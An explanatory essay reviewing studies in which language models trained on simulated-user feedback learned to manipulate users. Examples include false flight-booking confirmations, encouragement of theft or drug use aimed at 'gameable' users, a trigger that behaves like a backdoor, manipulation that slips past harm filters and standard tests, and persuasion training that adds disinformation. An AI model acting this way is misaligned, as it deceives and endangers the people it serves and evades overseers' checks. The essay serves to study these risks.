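# Whether manipulation learned against simulated users transfers to real people

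## Simulated users, feedback training and what "transfer" means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to generate text from enormous amounts of writing. This learning alone produces a poor assistant, so developers improve the model, partly by having it answer people, collecting ratings of the answers, and adjusting the model to make highly rated answers more common. Often a second language model, which researchers call a simulated user, replaces the people by writing the user's messages, rating the answers, or both.

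Assistants trained against simulated users have sometimes learned to manipulate them. It is hard to say whether the same would happen with real people, because "transfer" can mean at least three things, and one can occur without the others. An outline of the training comes first, followed by the terms needed to tell these meanings apart.

### Training on feedback

Developers use the ratings in a stage called reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes responses, reward signals rate each one, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Then the cycle repeats. A reward signal is anything that turns a response into a number. Developers usually combine several, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether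 users like it, and the weight on each shapes the resulting assistant.

In this cycle, the update makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it wrote when the rating was high, whether or not the developer would have approved of it.

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators rate a sample of outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the assistant is trained to maximize the predicted ratings. Developers have also used feedback from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) takes its reward from the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, and mentions a thumbs-up, the tone of the next message and whether the person comes back the next day as other possible signals. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains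 that user feedback costs the provider nothing, tracks what the business wants and could help tailor assistants to each customer. It also warns that a model can learn tricks for particular sorts of user, because users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. Paid annotation mostly avoids this danger, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

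### Why developers simulate users

A conversation needs a partner who responds to what the assistant has just written. Old chat logs are of limited use because they record people's replies to some other assistant. A developer can either release the current model, gather feedback, retrain and release again, or simulate the users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that simulation scales, is cheap, and spares people from dealing with a half-trained model. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *MIMESIS*, a Meta project to build a better simulator, that conversations with humans are also difficult to reproduce.

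Protecting people is the most important consideration in manipulation research. Williams and colleagues set up conversations with simulated users who feel drawn to drugs or theft, and they cite both ethics and cost as reasons for not recruiting real users.

Most simulated users are role-playing simulators, which are general assistant models instructed to act as a user. Suh and colleagues, for example, also instructed the model to avoid being too detailed. A fine-tuned simulator is trained further on messages from real users, often from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT.

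### Writing messages and rating the assistant

A simulated user may write the person's side of the conversation, rate the assistant, or both, and it can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "sim2real gap" from robotics, where it means the difference between a simulation and the real world. The paper distinguishes a behavioural gap, where simulated users talk and react differently from people, from an evaluative gap, where their ratings differ from the ones people give.

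Systems differ in whether the same model writes the user's messages and scores the assistant's replies. Suh and colleagues have the simulator write the messages and separate judge models do the scoring. The judges see the user's underlying goal, while the assistant has to infer it. Williams and colleagues prompt a model to take the user's perspective and rate each reply from 1 to 10. If the conversation continues, they prompt a model separately for the user's next message. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) use one simulator for both, which produces a private thought and a rating from 1 to 5 before each message. They do this because users may never say what they think of a reply, and someone who notices that an answer is incomplete may simply rephrase the request.

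A little notation shows where each job enters. In a simplified form of the objective that Phan and colleagues use, training searches for the assistant settings θ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_{\theta,u}}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

τ is a whole conversation, P gives the probability of each conversation when this assistant talks with user *u*, and R is the conversation's score. J is the average score. The user's messages affect P, and the ratings affect R.

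An error in P means the assistant practises in the wrong situations. Suppose simulated travellers never ask a booking assistant for a reference number. The assistant gets no practice with that request, so we can't predict how it will respond when a real traveller makes it. An error in R means the assistant learns the wrong lesson, even if the situations are lifelike. Suppose the simulated traveller does ask for the number, receives an evasive answer and still gives full marks. The assistant may well be evasive in real conversations too, since they look just like the ones it trained on, even though real travellers would have marked it down.

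### Three rewards and a failed booking

The booking assistant comes from an experiment by Williams and colleagues, and it illustrates the remaining definitions. A person asks the assistant to book a flight. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error. The person can see the chat but not the tool's output. The assistant can admit the failure or write that the flight is booked.

How good each reply is depends on which reward is used to judge it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who judge a model's answers, distinguishes three. The true reward, which the paper calls the oracle reward, measures what the person or developer actually wants. Here that is a seat on the plane or, failing that, prompt word that there is none. Measuring it generally takes experts with no time limit, though in this case the airline's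 records would be enough. The human reward is the rating that real people would give, often in a hurry and with partial information. The proxy reward is the automatic score used in training, because asking a person to rate every response would cost too much. With simulated users, the proxy is the rating from the simulated user or from a judge model.

The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

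| Reply after the tool fails | Proxy reward | Human reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the error and suggests the airline's website | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Reports that the flight is booked | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Repeats the word "confirmed" thirty times | 10 | 1 | 0 |

If training moves the assistant from admitting errors to giving false confirmations, the proxy and human rewards both rise while the true reward falls to zero. A developer who looks only at the ratings would think the product was improving. If the assistant instead learns to repeat "confirmed" thirty times, only the proxy reward rises. Wen and colleagues consider this kind of failure less harmful, because people who recognise a bad output can reject it. They also consider it easier to produce, because the model trains directly against the proxy, while a trick must generalise beyond the proxy to work on people.

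The human reward also depends on when the traveller gives the rating. The 8 in the table is an immediate rating, which the traveller gives before learning how things turned out. A hindsight rating, collected at the check-in desk, would presumably be lower.

In ordinary RLHF, the proxy is based on human ratings, so it inherits human weaknesses. A role-playing simulator's ratings depend on its instructions and on what the underlying model learned about people. The simulator may share human weaknesses, lack them or have others of its own, and nothing in the training process checks which is the case.

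Williams and colleagues call the false confirmation a case of feedback gaming, which means raising the score by influencing the person who gives it instead of serving that person better. They describe a user as gameable if harmful means can lead that user to give positive feedback. Flattery or encouragement works better on some users than others, but nearly every user is gameable through a hidden tool error because users can't see the error.

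### Manipulation and sycophancy

Most definitions would count the false confirmation as manipulation, though they stress different features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, whereas rational persuasion uses honest arguments and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) characterize manipulation as getting around a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They treat this as a harm in itself, even when the attempt fails. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of an agent that deliberately shares inaccurate information to get someone to act against their own interests.

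There is no consensus on how to define manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, trace the disagreement to four features that a definition may or may not require: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Harm is contentious because some influence that bypasses deliberation seems benign, such as a default setting that leads more people to register as organ donors. Intent is especially contentious for machines.

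The working definition of manipulation here is influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses or limited knowledge, against that person's interests. It requires harm, so it excludes the organ-donor default. It does not require intent, so a language model's false confirmations can be counted without settling whether the model intends anything.

Sycophancy, a related idea, means agreeing with or flattering a user because it earns approval. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition, a tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. That covers agreement but not flattery, and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats the two as separate behaviours, echoing a false claim and praising the user excessively. An assistant that flatters a traveller for choosing Lisbon in August is sycophantic but probably hurts no one.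 If the traveller says that an expired passport will surely be fine, and the assistant agrees to win approval, the reply is both sycophantic and manipulative. The false confirmation is manipulative but not strictly sycophantic, because the traveller has expressed no opinion to agree with.

### Transfer of behaviour, effect and incentive

Suppose an assistant has learned from simulated travellers to report failed bookings as successes. Transfer of behaviour means that it also gives false confirmations to real people. Transfer of effect means that false confirmations change real people's beliefs, choices or ratings. Transfer of incentive means that feedback from real people would reward false confirmations, so an assistant trained on that feedback would learn to give them even if it had never been trained with simulated users.

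The distinction between behaviour and effect follows Akbulut and colleagues' distinction between propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) and efficacy (how much people's beliefs and actions change after talking with it). In Carroll and colleagues' terms, there is an incentive for a behaviour, roughly, when it raises the reward a system receives in training.

Manipulative behaviour can transfer to real users even if it fails to deceive them. For example, an assistant might falsely tell a real traveller that their flight is booked. The traveller notices that no email has arrived, books through the airline instead and leaves a thumbs-down. Further training on such feedback would tend to eliminate the behaviour.

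The assistant may give false confirmations only in reply to messages that resemble those of its simulated travellers. If real travellers write differently, the behaviour will not transfer. Researchers could still show people a false confirmation they wrote themselves and find that people believe it and stop looking for flights, which would be an effect on real people. If the company asks for ratings only after the date of travel, these people will rate the reply harshly, so their ratings will create no incentive to give false confirmations.

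An incentive can exist even if no model acts on it. Carroll and colleagues mention limited data and insufficient training among the reasons a system might not. For example, real travellers might give a thumbs-up to every false confirmation from other assistants, while this assistant admits its errors to them, whatever it did in simulation. Incentive is harder to separate from effect, because a reward cannot rise unless somebody's feedback changes. But only the feedback has to change. A traveller might recognise a cheerful confirmation as false, book elsewhere, and still tap the heart because the reply was friendly, when a curt admission of failure would have earned nothing. The false confirmation would then increase the reward without changing the traveller's beliefs or plans.

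A simulator artefact is a result that depends on quirks of the simulated user that real people lack. The assistant's behaviour is an artefact if it gives false confirmations only to travellers who state name, dates and seat preference in one tidy paragraph, and real travellers never write that way. The apparent effect is an artefact if the simulated traveller accepts any confirmation because its instructions make it trusting, while real people ask for the reference number. The incentive is an artefact if the simulated rater gives high marks to any reply containing the word "confirmed" and real people do not. Running more simulations of the same kind will not expose these artefacts. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments, notes that evaluation becomes circular when language models both play the users and judge the results, because an improvement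 may reflect a better fit to the evaluator and not to real users.

Artefacts of the simulation can also hide manipulation. If a simulated user never gets lonely, an assistant gets no reward for exploiting loneliness, so finding no manipulation with that user is weak evidence of how the assistant would treat lonely people.

To test whether behaviour transfers, researchers have to let people talk to the simulator-trained model, or at least give it messages that people wrote, and count the manipulative replies. Measurements of how realistically simulators write are indirect evidence. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person actually changes, so testing whether the effect transfers requires human participants. It also requires a comparison group, but the manipulative replies can come from any source. To test whether the incentive transfers, researchers need to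 know how real people rate manipulative and honest replies, both immediately and in hindsight, and what models learn when developers train on those ratings. Comparisons between simulated and human ratings also help answer this question.

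## Experiments in which models learned to manipulate simulated users

The failed flight booking comes from a larger experiment that Williams and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested what an assistant learns when its developer trains it on users' approval and some users approve of harmful replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training, against simulated users in four settings. In all four, the model learned to act against the interests of the simulated users it was meant to help.

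### The training loop

Each conversation began from a situation that another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written in advance. A situation contained a user's message and, depending on the setting, notes about the user or earlier conversation. Claude wrote about 128,000 situations on 28 topics, such as gambling, theft and hotel reservations. Williams and colleagues wanted so many because they never showed the assistant the same one twice, so that it could not memorise good replies and had to find strategies that worked on new users.

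The assistant wrote a reply, and a language model simulating the user rated it from 1 to 10. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, and use the result as the reward. If the simulator assigned a 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 7, the reward would be 7.6.

Real users only occasionally press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Models were very bad at imitating this, so the researchers derived the thumbs from the ratings. In each round, they labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and trained only on those.

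The update used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues designed for feedback on single replies, such as a thumbs-up. Many methods of learning from preferences need two replies to the same message and a record of which was better. KTO needs only one reply and a label of good or bad.

For a message *x* and a reply *y*, KTO first measures how much more likely the reply has become than it was under a fixed reference version of the model:

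$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, and π_ref is the probability under the reference version. KTO then compares *r* with *z*, which measures how far the model has drifted from the reference on average, and gives the example a value:

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_{+}\,\sigma(\beta(r - z)) & \text{for a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_{-}\,\sigma(\beta(z - r)) & \text{for a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

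The function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between 0 and 1. β controls how quickly the curve levels off, and the two λ weights set how much good and bad examples count. Training raises the average *v*, so replies with a thumbs-up become more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. Because the curve flattens at both ends, training has little further effect on an example that has already moved a long way. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel each further gain or loss less.

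The updated model then held a new batch of conversations, and the cycle repeated until the average rating stopped rising. Williams and colleagues reported results for the version with the highest average rating, since a developer would probably choose that version.

With users who rewarded harmful replies, the model began producing them within a few rounds, and they grew more extreme from there. This was not obvious in advance, because KTO can reinforce only what the model happens to write, and a safety-trained model hardly ever recommends heroin. The researchers suggest that KTO picks up small differences among acceptable replies, so that a reply that dwells a little less on the dangers of gambling would score a little higher, and the next round would start from there. Training the model to imitate its best-rated conversations instead gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably,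 so the behaviour is probably not peculiar to KTO.

### Four settings

| Setting | Situation | Model that rated | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user feels drawn to one of 12 harmful behaviours | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Approval of the behaviour | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Replies that mention no error | To confirm bookings falsely, talk users out of booking or ignore the failure |
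| Advice on a risky action | A user is unsure whether to do something risky | GPT-4o-mini | Replies that please the user, who enjoys the action if they take it | To leave out the risks and encourage the action |
| Political questions | A user's question hints at one of four ideologies | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Agreement with the ideology | To agree with even extreme views |

To measure the change, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read transcripts and score them for harm or deception. In the setting with risky actions, they counted how often the simulated user took the action. Before training, the assistant behaved acceptably almost everywhere, except in some advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. After training, the rate of problematic conversations was much higher in all four settings.

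In therapy talk, the simulator's instructions specified what the user wanted to hear. On the topic of overspending, the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". One simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery habit who was thinking of stealing medication to pay for more tickets. The trained assistant called the plan clever, described the theft as borrowing and advised her on how to avoid being caught. There is a separate dispute about whether instructions like these made the result a foregone conclusion.

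The booking experiment needed much less scripting. The rating model was told only that long and repetitive replies are bad and that the user dislikes errors, which is true of most travellers. The assistant's instructions prohibited giving ticket details after an error, and the error message often repeated this, but the trained assistant still gave false confirmations. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as though the tool had not failed. The instructions may have made this easier by pointing out that users would not know about an error unless the assistant told them.

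The advice setting comes closest to what people usually mean by manipulation, because the assistant could raise its score by changing what the user did. Each user was undecided about taking a risky action. After the assistant replied, GPT-4o-mini rated how likely the user was to take the action on a five-point scale, and the program randomly decided whether the user did, with higher ratings making it more likely. Users who took the action had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation favorably. In one example, a transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained assistant suggested that one missed dose would hardly matter, and the simulated patient skipped it and reported feeling free. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini in this setting because Llama did not simulate users convincingly.

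The trained assistant became extremely sycophantic on political questions. When a user asked whether violence is sometimes necessary to bring about change, it agreed and praised Stalin for crushing his opponents. This is harmful but less clearly manipulative, since the user already held the view.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is unrealistic. Real booking tools do not always fail, and real people who take foolish risks do not always enjoy them. They set out to show that harmful behaviour can emerge from user feedback, not to estimate how often it would. By that standard, booking is the most persuasive of the four, because it does not need users who reward bad advice.

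### Picking out 2% of users

Williams and colleagues first assumed that every user in the therapy-talk experiment rewards encouragement. Many real people would surely prefer a therapist who told them hard truths, so the researchers mixed two populations of users whose descriptions and ratings both differed.

Every simulated user came with a page of notes, formatted as if the assistant had saved them from earlier sessions, giving a name, age, job, history and character traits. For gameable users, the researchers asked Claude to write traits implying that the person was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and easy to convince. For independent users, the traits implied that the person made their own decisions. The simulator gave high ratings to replies that approved of the harmful behaviour when the user was gameable, and to replies that discouraged it when the user was independent.

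When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll said the assistant treated the other 98% much the same as before training. The researchers gave the example of two simulated users who differed only in their character traits. Both were a restaurant owner called Mateo who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife, and both sent the same message asking for help with his anger. The assistant offered to help the independent Mateo explore the causes of his stress, but advised the gullible one to yell at his staff and family more often.

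A little algebra explains why such a small minority is enough. Suppose that encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by *G* compared with good advice, and lowers an independent user's rating by *L*. Let *q* be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the assistant can see. Encouragement raises the average rating when

$$qG > (1 - q)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

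If *G* and *L* are equal, the threshold is 50%. For an assistant that can't tell users apart, *q* is 0.02 for every user, so it earns the most reward by giving everyone good advice. If notes reveal who is gameable, *q* rises to nearly 1 for those users and falls to nearly 0 for the rest. The rarity of gameable users then matters only because the assistant must encounter enough of them in training to learn from.

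The result therefore depends on whether the assistant can recognise gameable users. The notes made this very easy, because the word "gullible" almost describes someone whom flattery will please. After reviewers raised this concern, Williams and colleagues ran four more versions in which half of the users were gameable and the notes did not call anyone gullible.

In one experiment, the notes included only the user's favourite colour. Gameable users had red things, such as a lucky armband, and independent users had blue ones. The assistant learned to encourage the users with red things, and it learned faster than when users were described as gullible. The researchers suspect that calling someone gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first, so it takes longer to learn that encouragement is rewarded.

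The other versions had no notes. When the opening messages differed fairly clearly, the assistant again learned faster than in the original experiment. With subtler differences, it struggled to tell users apart after one message but did better after two. In the hardest version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the assistant had to tell them apart from the second message. It encouraged harmful behaviour in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with independent ones. The highest rate it could have reached was probably around 90%, because the judge model did not count encouragement on milder topics, such as overeating, as harmful unless the notes described the user as gullible.

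These versions show that the assistant did not need the word "gullible" to target gameable users. But half the users in them were gameable, so they do not show that it could find a 2% minority without that word. If the rates of 75% and 20% stayed the same in a population with 2% gameable users, then out of every 1,000 conversations, 15 harmful replies would go to gameable users and 196 to independent ones, who would rate them badly. Further training would presumably make the assistant more cautious, and the researchers expect the rates to depend on the mix of users. Whether an assistant can target a small minority of real users therefore depends on how much those users reveal, in their messages or in stored memories, about what they will reward.

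Gameable users also differed from gullible people in that they never changed their minds about a reply. Williams and colleagues point out that these users always rewarded approval of the harmful behaviour and never rewarded anything else. The assistant learned which users wanted approval, but it did not have to learn how to win over someone who would otherwise have objected.

Once the assistant had learned the cue, a short description of the user was enough to trigger harmful advice. Williams and colleagues asked one trained model whether to try methamphetamine, and it strongly advised against it. When they asked again with two added lines of notes describing a user who depended on the chatbot and treated its words as absolute truth, it recommended the drug. Researchers call a hidden trigger of this kind a backdoor. People usually create backdoors by deliberately tampering with a model, but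 this one came from ordinary feedback.

The researchers also had the model reason on a private scratchpad before replying, where it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In a test designed to rule out such justifications, the model had notes stating that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. Only one of 20 replies advised him against it, and another claimed that the doctors were wrong. In rare cases, the model wrote openly about exploiting the user's vulnerabilities. Scratchpad reasoning does not reliably reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone. The results do suggest that a developer who read the reasoning would often find what looked like sincere concern for the user.

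### Remedies and standard tests

Developers have two obvious ways to prevent this: adding safety training and removing bad examples. Williams and colleagues tried both.

For the safety training, the researchers mixed in examples from two public collections of human judgements about harmful and harmless replies. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data.

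To filter the training data, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini veto any conversations that seemed harmful before the assistant could learn from them. They tried a plain instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale, as well as a version that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version solved the problem, and it failed for different reasons in different settings.

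In therapy talk and political questions, the filter worked and the conversations it let through were much less harmful, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from them. If the less cautious of two acceptable replies keeps getting the better rating, training makes the assistant more reckless even when no single example is reckless. In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed much of the bad behaviour. This happened in booking even though the filter could see the failed tool call and the filter's instructions described hiding an error as deception.

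Filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned another way to avoid mentioning errors. After ordinary training, it invented ticket details for a simulated user who wanted a film festival pass and worried that subtitles might be tiring. After training with the filter, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer. A user would eventually discover a false confirmation, but might never realise that this advice covered up a failure. Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole, with manipulation returning in a subtler form as long as the feedback rewards it.

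The researchers also checked whether a developer could have detected the problem with standard tests. They used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, and higher scores are worse on all three. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how much its comments on a piece of work change when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test measures how often a model completes a sentence offensively.

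| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on a risky action | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

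Two of the models trained only on gameable users scored somewhat worse on quiz answers and toxicity. But the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no worse than the original, and the booking model's scores did not change. Adding safety data gave the best scores in the table for quiz answers and toxicity but did not remove the harmful behaviour. The tests contain no gameable users, so a model that misbehaves only with such users can easily pass.

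Williams and colleagues found that the behaviour carried over easily to simulated conversations on topics the assistant had not trained on, and sometimes to entirely different settings. For instance, a model trained only on advice about risky actions also gave false booking confirmations. This is relevant to whether the behaviour transfers to real people because it shows that the assistant had learned something broader than a set of phrases for one simulated user. However, the new conversations came from the same research team, had the same style, and rewarded similar behaviour.

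### Larger models and longer conversations

All of these results come from small models released in 2024. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has about eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Williams and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, which have about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour rose significantly there too. The researchers had spent less effort tuning the training for these models, and they regard the results as a lower limit.

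The repetitions show that the result does not depend on a quirk of Llama or on a model being as small as eight billion parameters, but they do not show what the same training would do to a much more capable assistant. Such a model might have firmer safety training to overcome, but it might also be better at noticing which users are gameable and at finding replies that no filter catches. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. When they trained on conversations of up to ten exchanges, however, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour rose no further than with one or two exchanges.

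### Simulated buyers, voters and readers

The simulated users in therapy talk had explicit instructions to reward harmful replies. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when the audience has no such instructions and picks the message it likes better.

They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on three tasks. In the sales task, the model read a description of an electronics product from Amazon and wrote a pitch for it. In the election task, it turned the biography of a real congressional candidate into a short campaign speech. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. They instructed the model to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

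GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography. Some biographies were taken from film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The model being trained wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or event, and each audience member wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages. The audience read only the messages, so it could not check them against the source.

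El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. In a method they call text feedback, it also learns to predict what the audience thought, which might teach it why a message won. With *a* for the source material, *m*\* for the winning message and *t*ᵢ for the thoughts of audience member *i*, text feedback minimises

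$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(m^{*} \mid a) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. Accuracy does not appear in either method, except insofar as the audience prefers it.

The researchers then had each trained model compete against its original version on material that neither had seen. Each would win half the time if the audience had no preference, so the researchers reported the gain in percentage points above 50. They also used GPT-4o to check every message for several kinds of bad behaviour. The table shows the results for text feedback.

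| Task | Model | Gain in points | Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

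Populist language in the campaign speeches also rose, from 23% to 25% for Llama and from 27% to 30% for Qwen. Social media posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal behaviour increased for both models but remained rare, at under 2%.

Some of the trained models' fabrications were obvious. One sales pitch advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention the material. One post said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78 deaths. El and Zou conclude that competing for an audience makes models less honest. They observe some increase in the measured behaviour in nine of the ten pairings of model and behaviour.

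The evidence that models became less honest as they got better at their tasks is uneven, and in sales the pattern is hard to see. The paper's summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from two different training runs. The run with the 6.3-point gain in sales had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. Both rises in deception are also relative to a very low starting rate. The 14% rise took Llama from 2.3% deceptive pitches to 2.6%, or about three more among the 1,024 products in the test. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and its figures for the untrained model alone ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, so the increase could easily be noise. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more clearly, but its sales hardly improved.

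The evidence is stronger for the news posts that Qwen wrote. Its disinformation almost tripled, all three checks gave nearly the same figure, and it had the largest gain in popularity of any run in the table. On the same task, however, Llama became more popular and less prone to disinformation. The measure is also crude, because GPT-4o counted a message as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source, even if the claim was true.

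El and Zou repeated everything with a different simulated audience, which is the study's most useful test for simulator artefacts. The same model played the audience, but each member was described only by age, sex, education level, income and urban or rural home, rather than by a biography. The gains in popularity remained. Averaged across models and training methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, relative to the untrained models. But disinformation in campaign speeches, which had risen by 25% with the first audience, did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly. Because changing the audience descriptions was enough to remove the rise in disinformation, the size of that effect with real people is unknown.

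El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. They recruited 40 participants online and excluded two who failed attention checks. The remaining 38 participants compared pairs of pitches for 49 products, with one pitch in each pair written by the original Llama and the other by the version trained with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it received from the simulated audience. The reported odds against a chance result are probably too high, because the calculation treats the 925 choices as independent even though they came from 38 people judging the same few dozen pairs.

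This is evidence that persuasive skill learned on simulated buyers works on real ones, but it shows little about whether deception does. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a false claim, so participants must have preferred the rest for other reasons, such as livelier writing. They also never bought anything, so they never discovered that a case was not silicone. El and Zou suggest that training on real feedback might reduce fabrication, since real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims.

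## What a result obtained with scripted vulnerable users can prove

In the therapy-talk experiment, the researchers gave the rating model written instructions specifying which users wanted encouragement to overspend, drink or steal. One could object that the assistant learned only what was in this script, and that real people follow no script. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings do not represent real users in general. They argue that the result still matters because a few real people probably do rate replies this way, and those few may be enough for an assistant to learn the same behaviour.

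### The argument from a small minority

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some real users, perhaps a small minority, give gameable feedback.
2. An assistant can recognise those users from their messages or from stored notes.
3. The training data contain enough of their conversations to learn from.
4. Therefore, training on user feedback will teach the assistant to act harmfully towards those users while treating everyone else well.

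The experiment mainly supports the claim that targeting follows when some users are gameable, cues identify them and there are enough conversations. The researchers built these conditions into the simulation by writing the gameable users, supplying the cues and choosing the number of conversations, and they then observed targeting. Other evidence is needed to determine whether the same conditions hold for real people.

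*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) separates two aims that reinforcement learning researchers often confuse. One is to get the best possible score in a particular simulator. The other is to use the simulator as a proxy to find out how a system would learn in the real world. A fair proxy rules out anything the real world would not allow, such as rewinding to an earlier moment and trying something else.

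Williams and colleagues' training loop mostly passes this test. The assistant had one attempt at each situation and received the kind of feedback a company could collect. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence of how this sort of training behaves when users give certain ratings, but it can't show that real people would give them.

### Who gives gameable feedback

Williams and colleagues give four reasons to expect some real users to reward harmful replies. People like replies that validate their opinions and wishes. They are short-sighted, and may reward advice whose downsides appear later. They often can't see what the assistant actually did. And a few may reward harmful replies on purpose, to steer the model.

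Real ratings provide some evidence for the first two. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The paper also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a larger share of thumbs-ups than average to conversations in which Claude might have distorted their beliefs or taken over their moral judgements or personal decisions, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when users acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, as one would expect if people reward bad advice until they notice the harm.

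This makes the first premise plausible but doesn't show how many users are gameable. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more careful replies. Vulnerable users also aren't necessarily gameable, since someone in crisis may well prefer honest advice.

Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but the platforms were companion apps, which may attract more lonely or troubled people.

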